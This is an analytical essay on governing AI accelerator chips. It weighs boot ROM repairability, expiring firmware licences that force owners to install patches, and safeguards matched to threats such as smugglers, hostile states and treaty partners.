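The average value of u can mislead. Suppose 90% of chips belong to honest owners who install every repair, and 10% belong to owners who want to evade the rules and never install any. The average u is then 10%, and repairability looks worthwhile as long as k is below 4%.

Honest owners were not going to use the flaw, so the exposure that matters is on the other chips, where u is 100% and the limit on k is zero. For those chips, a patch route only adds the risk of a compromised update authority. A regulator should therefore estimate u for the owners it is worried about. Repairability is worthwhile for those owners' chips only if somebody can make unwilling owners install the repair.

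Voluntary repairs still have some value because they protect honest owners from thieves and outside hackers. Once most chips have the repair, the unrepaired ones also stand out, so a regulator with few inspectors would know which chips to inspect.

### Making owners install the repair

The mildest method is to restrict what out-of-date chips can do, for example by rejecting their attestations. In their 2024 proposal, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also refuse to work with less up-to-date ones, but they are unsure that this would be enough incentive to update. It would have little effect on an owner whose chips are all equally out of date.

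An expiring licence puts more pressure on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues describe a signed file that permits a chip to do a certain amount of work. When the chip has done it, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock some functions of its chips. Petrie and Aarne would add a minimum firmware version, which turns the licence into a way to force repairs. The parts of the file work as follows:

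| Part of the licence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| provider's signature | forging a licence |
| device number | using one chip's licence on another |
| licence number, which goes up each time | using an old licence again |
| limit on time or work | running forever without a new licence |
| lowest permitted firmware version | running without the latest repair |

The owner can bring the file to the chip by any route, so even a data centre with no internet connection can use licences.

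An unwilling owner will put off the repair until the current licence runs out, so the length of the licence adds to d. If the maker needs three months to write a patch and u is 10%, the formula gives:

| Length of licence | Longest wait for the repair | Limit on k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 3.9% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3.6% |
| 12 months | 15 months | 2.3% |

Even yearly licences preserve more than half of the original 4% limit. Whether unwilling owners install the repair matters much more than how quickly they do it, so a regulator need not insist on monthly renewals. Longer licences also reduce the damage if the provider has a technical failure or a government orders it to stop issuing them.

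A time limit requires a clock that the owner cannot stop or reset. The chip could count its processor's clock cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save up permitted work for later.

To limit the provider's power, flexHEG could let an unlicensed chip fall back to a baseline set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which it might, for example, still work in small clusters. This would reassure owners, but the baseline would have the same drawback as a boot ROM. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues warn that bugs in it "could not reliably be fixed later". An owner who found one could let the licence lapse on purpose to exploit it. The baseline should therefore be very simple and allow only uses that the regulator could tolerate even if the limit on cluster size partly failed.

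### When the licence check depends on the broken ROM

If the licence check is part of the firmware that the boot ROM starts, an owner with a boot ROM exploit can remove the check. For these owners, u returns to 100%, however short the licences are. Such licences can force owners to repair firmware that runs after the ROM, because a sound ROM rejects altered copies, but they cannot force anyone to repair the ROM itself.

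The licence check therefore has to run somewhere the exploit does not reach. It could run on a second processor with its own boot ROM, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for outside developers to add such a processor, because accelerators in different servers exchange data through it. An owner who broke the accelerator's ROM could still use the accelerator in its own server, but would find it hard to link thousands of accelerators for a large training run. Licences could then force repairs to the accelerator's ROM, but not to the guarantee processor's own ROM.

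A fixed circuit with no program could also enforce the licences. It would store the provider's public key, the device number and the number of the last licence, and would hold the accelerator in reset when a licence ran out. The circuit might be simple enough for engineers to prove all of its behaviour correct, but any mistake they missed would be permanent.

The designer could also put the ROM patch inside the licence file. The circuit would check the file, load the patch into the patch hardware, and only then let the processor start, so an owner could not use the licence without installing the patch. None of the chips described so far works this way, and the design would need rigorous testing, particularly against fault injection. The wire that holds the accelerator in reset would be an obvious target, so a tamper-responsive enclosure would be most useful there.

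The benefit depends on how likely the licence check is to survive a break of the ROM. If it has a 90% chance of surviving, u for unwilling owners is about 10%, and the limit on k is about 4%. If it has a 10% chance, u is about 90% and the limit is 0.45%. A supplier who offers forced updates should be able to explain which circuit stops a chip from running once its licence expires, and why controlling the boot ROM does not give control of that circuit.

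Makers could instead have the chip depend on secret data, by encrypting the accelerator's firmware or calibration settings with a key that the chip loses if someone opens the enclosure. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner who obtains the decrypted data once can unlock all of their chips, and that a single employee of the maker could leak it.

Licences also add a signing key, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. This risk should be part of k, and the licence key needs the same protection as the firmware keys.

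### Choosing by threat

Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people smuggle computers with Nvidia chips into China. Smugglers want to resell the chips, and most of them probably cannot find a boot ROM flaw, but they or their customers can download an exploit. The maker therefore needs to repair published flaws quickly and force the repair onto chips whose location it does not know. Expiring licences suit this threat well, because a smuggled chip needs a new licence wherever it is. The provider should refuse to issue one if the registered owner cannot account for the chip.

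A company under domestic law has staff who might report violations, premises that inspectors can enter, and a business to lose. Petrie and Aarne think the limited security of today's hardware may be enough for such a company, since it could hardly hide a major effort to defeat that security. The law can set a deadline for repairs, and regulators can use attestation to see who has missed it. An automatic shutdown is probably not worth the risk in this setting, because a failure at the licence provider could stop thousands of honest users' chips.

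A hostile state that admits no inspectors is the hardest case, because it can assign national laboratories to the problem, keep what they find secret, and refuse every update. Separate circuits and enclosures may delay it, but nobody can say for how long. The exporting government should block a sale unless it could accept the chips running with no rules at all. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, takes this approach by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

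Treaty partners accept inspection but do not trust each other's governments. Each will estimate k for itself, including the other's influence over the update authority. Requiring both to sign every update reduces concern about this influence, but it also lets a state that benefits from a flaw veto the repair. The treaty should specify in advance what happens if a repair is blocked. For example, if the parties have not approved a repair within 90 days of confirming a flaw, the affected chips could lose their verified status, and inspectors could monitor them in person until the dispute ends. Losing verified status is easier for a state to accept than a shutdown, and it still gives both sides a reason to sign.

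| Threat | Boot ROM | How repairs reach the chip | Safeguards outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | small, with a patch route that stays open after sale | licences of one to three months, checked by a circuit outside the ROM | register of owners, location checks |
| Company under domestic law | small, with a patch route that stays open after sale | legal deadline, with attestation of the patches in force | occasional inspections, fines |
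| Hostile state | frozen, unless a separate circuit can force repairs | short licences, which only buy time | no sale if losing control would be unacceptable |
| Treaty partner | published and open to sampling, with any patches under joint control | signatures from both sides, with inspectors to confirm installation | tamper-evident enclosures, in-person monitoring if the parties cannot agree on a repair |
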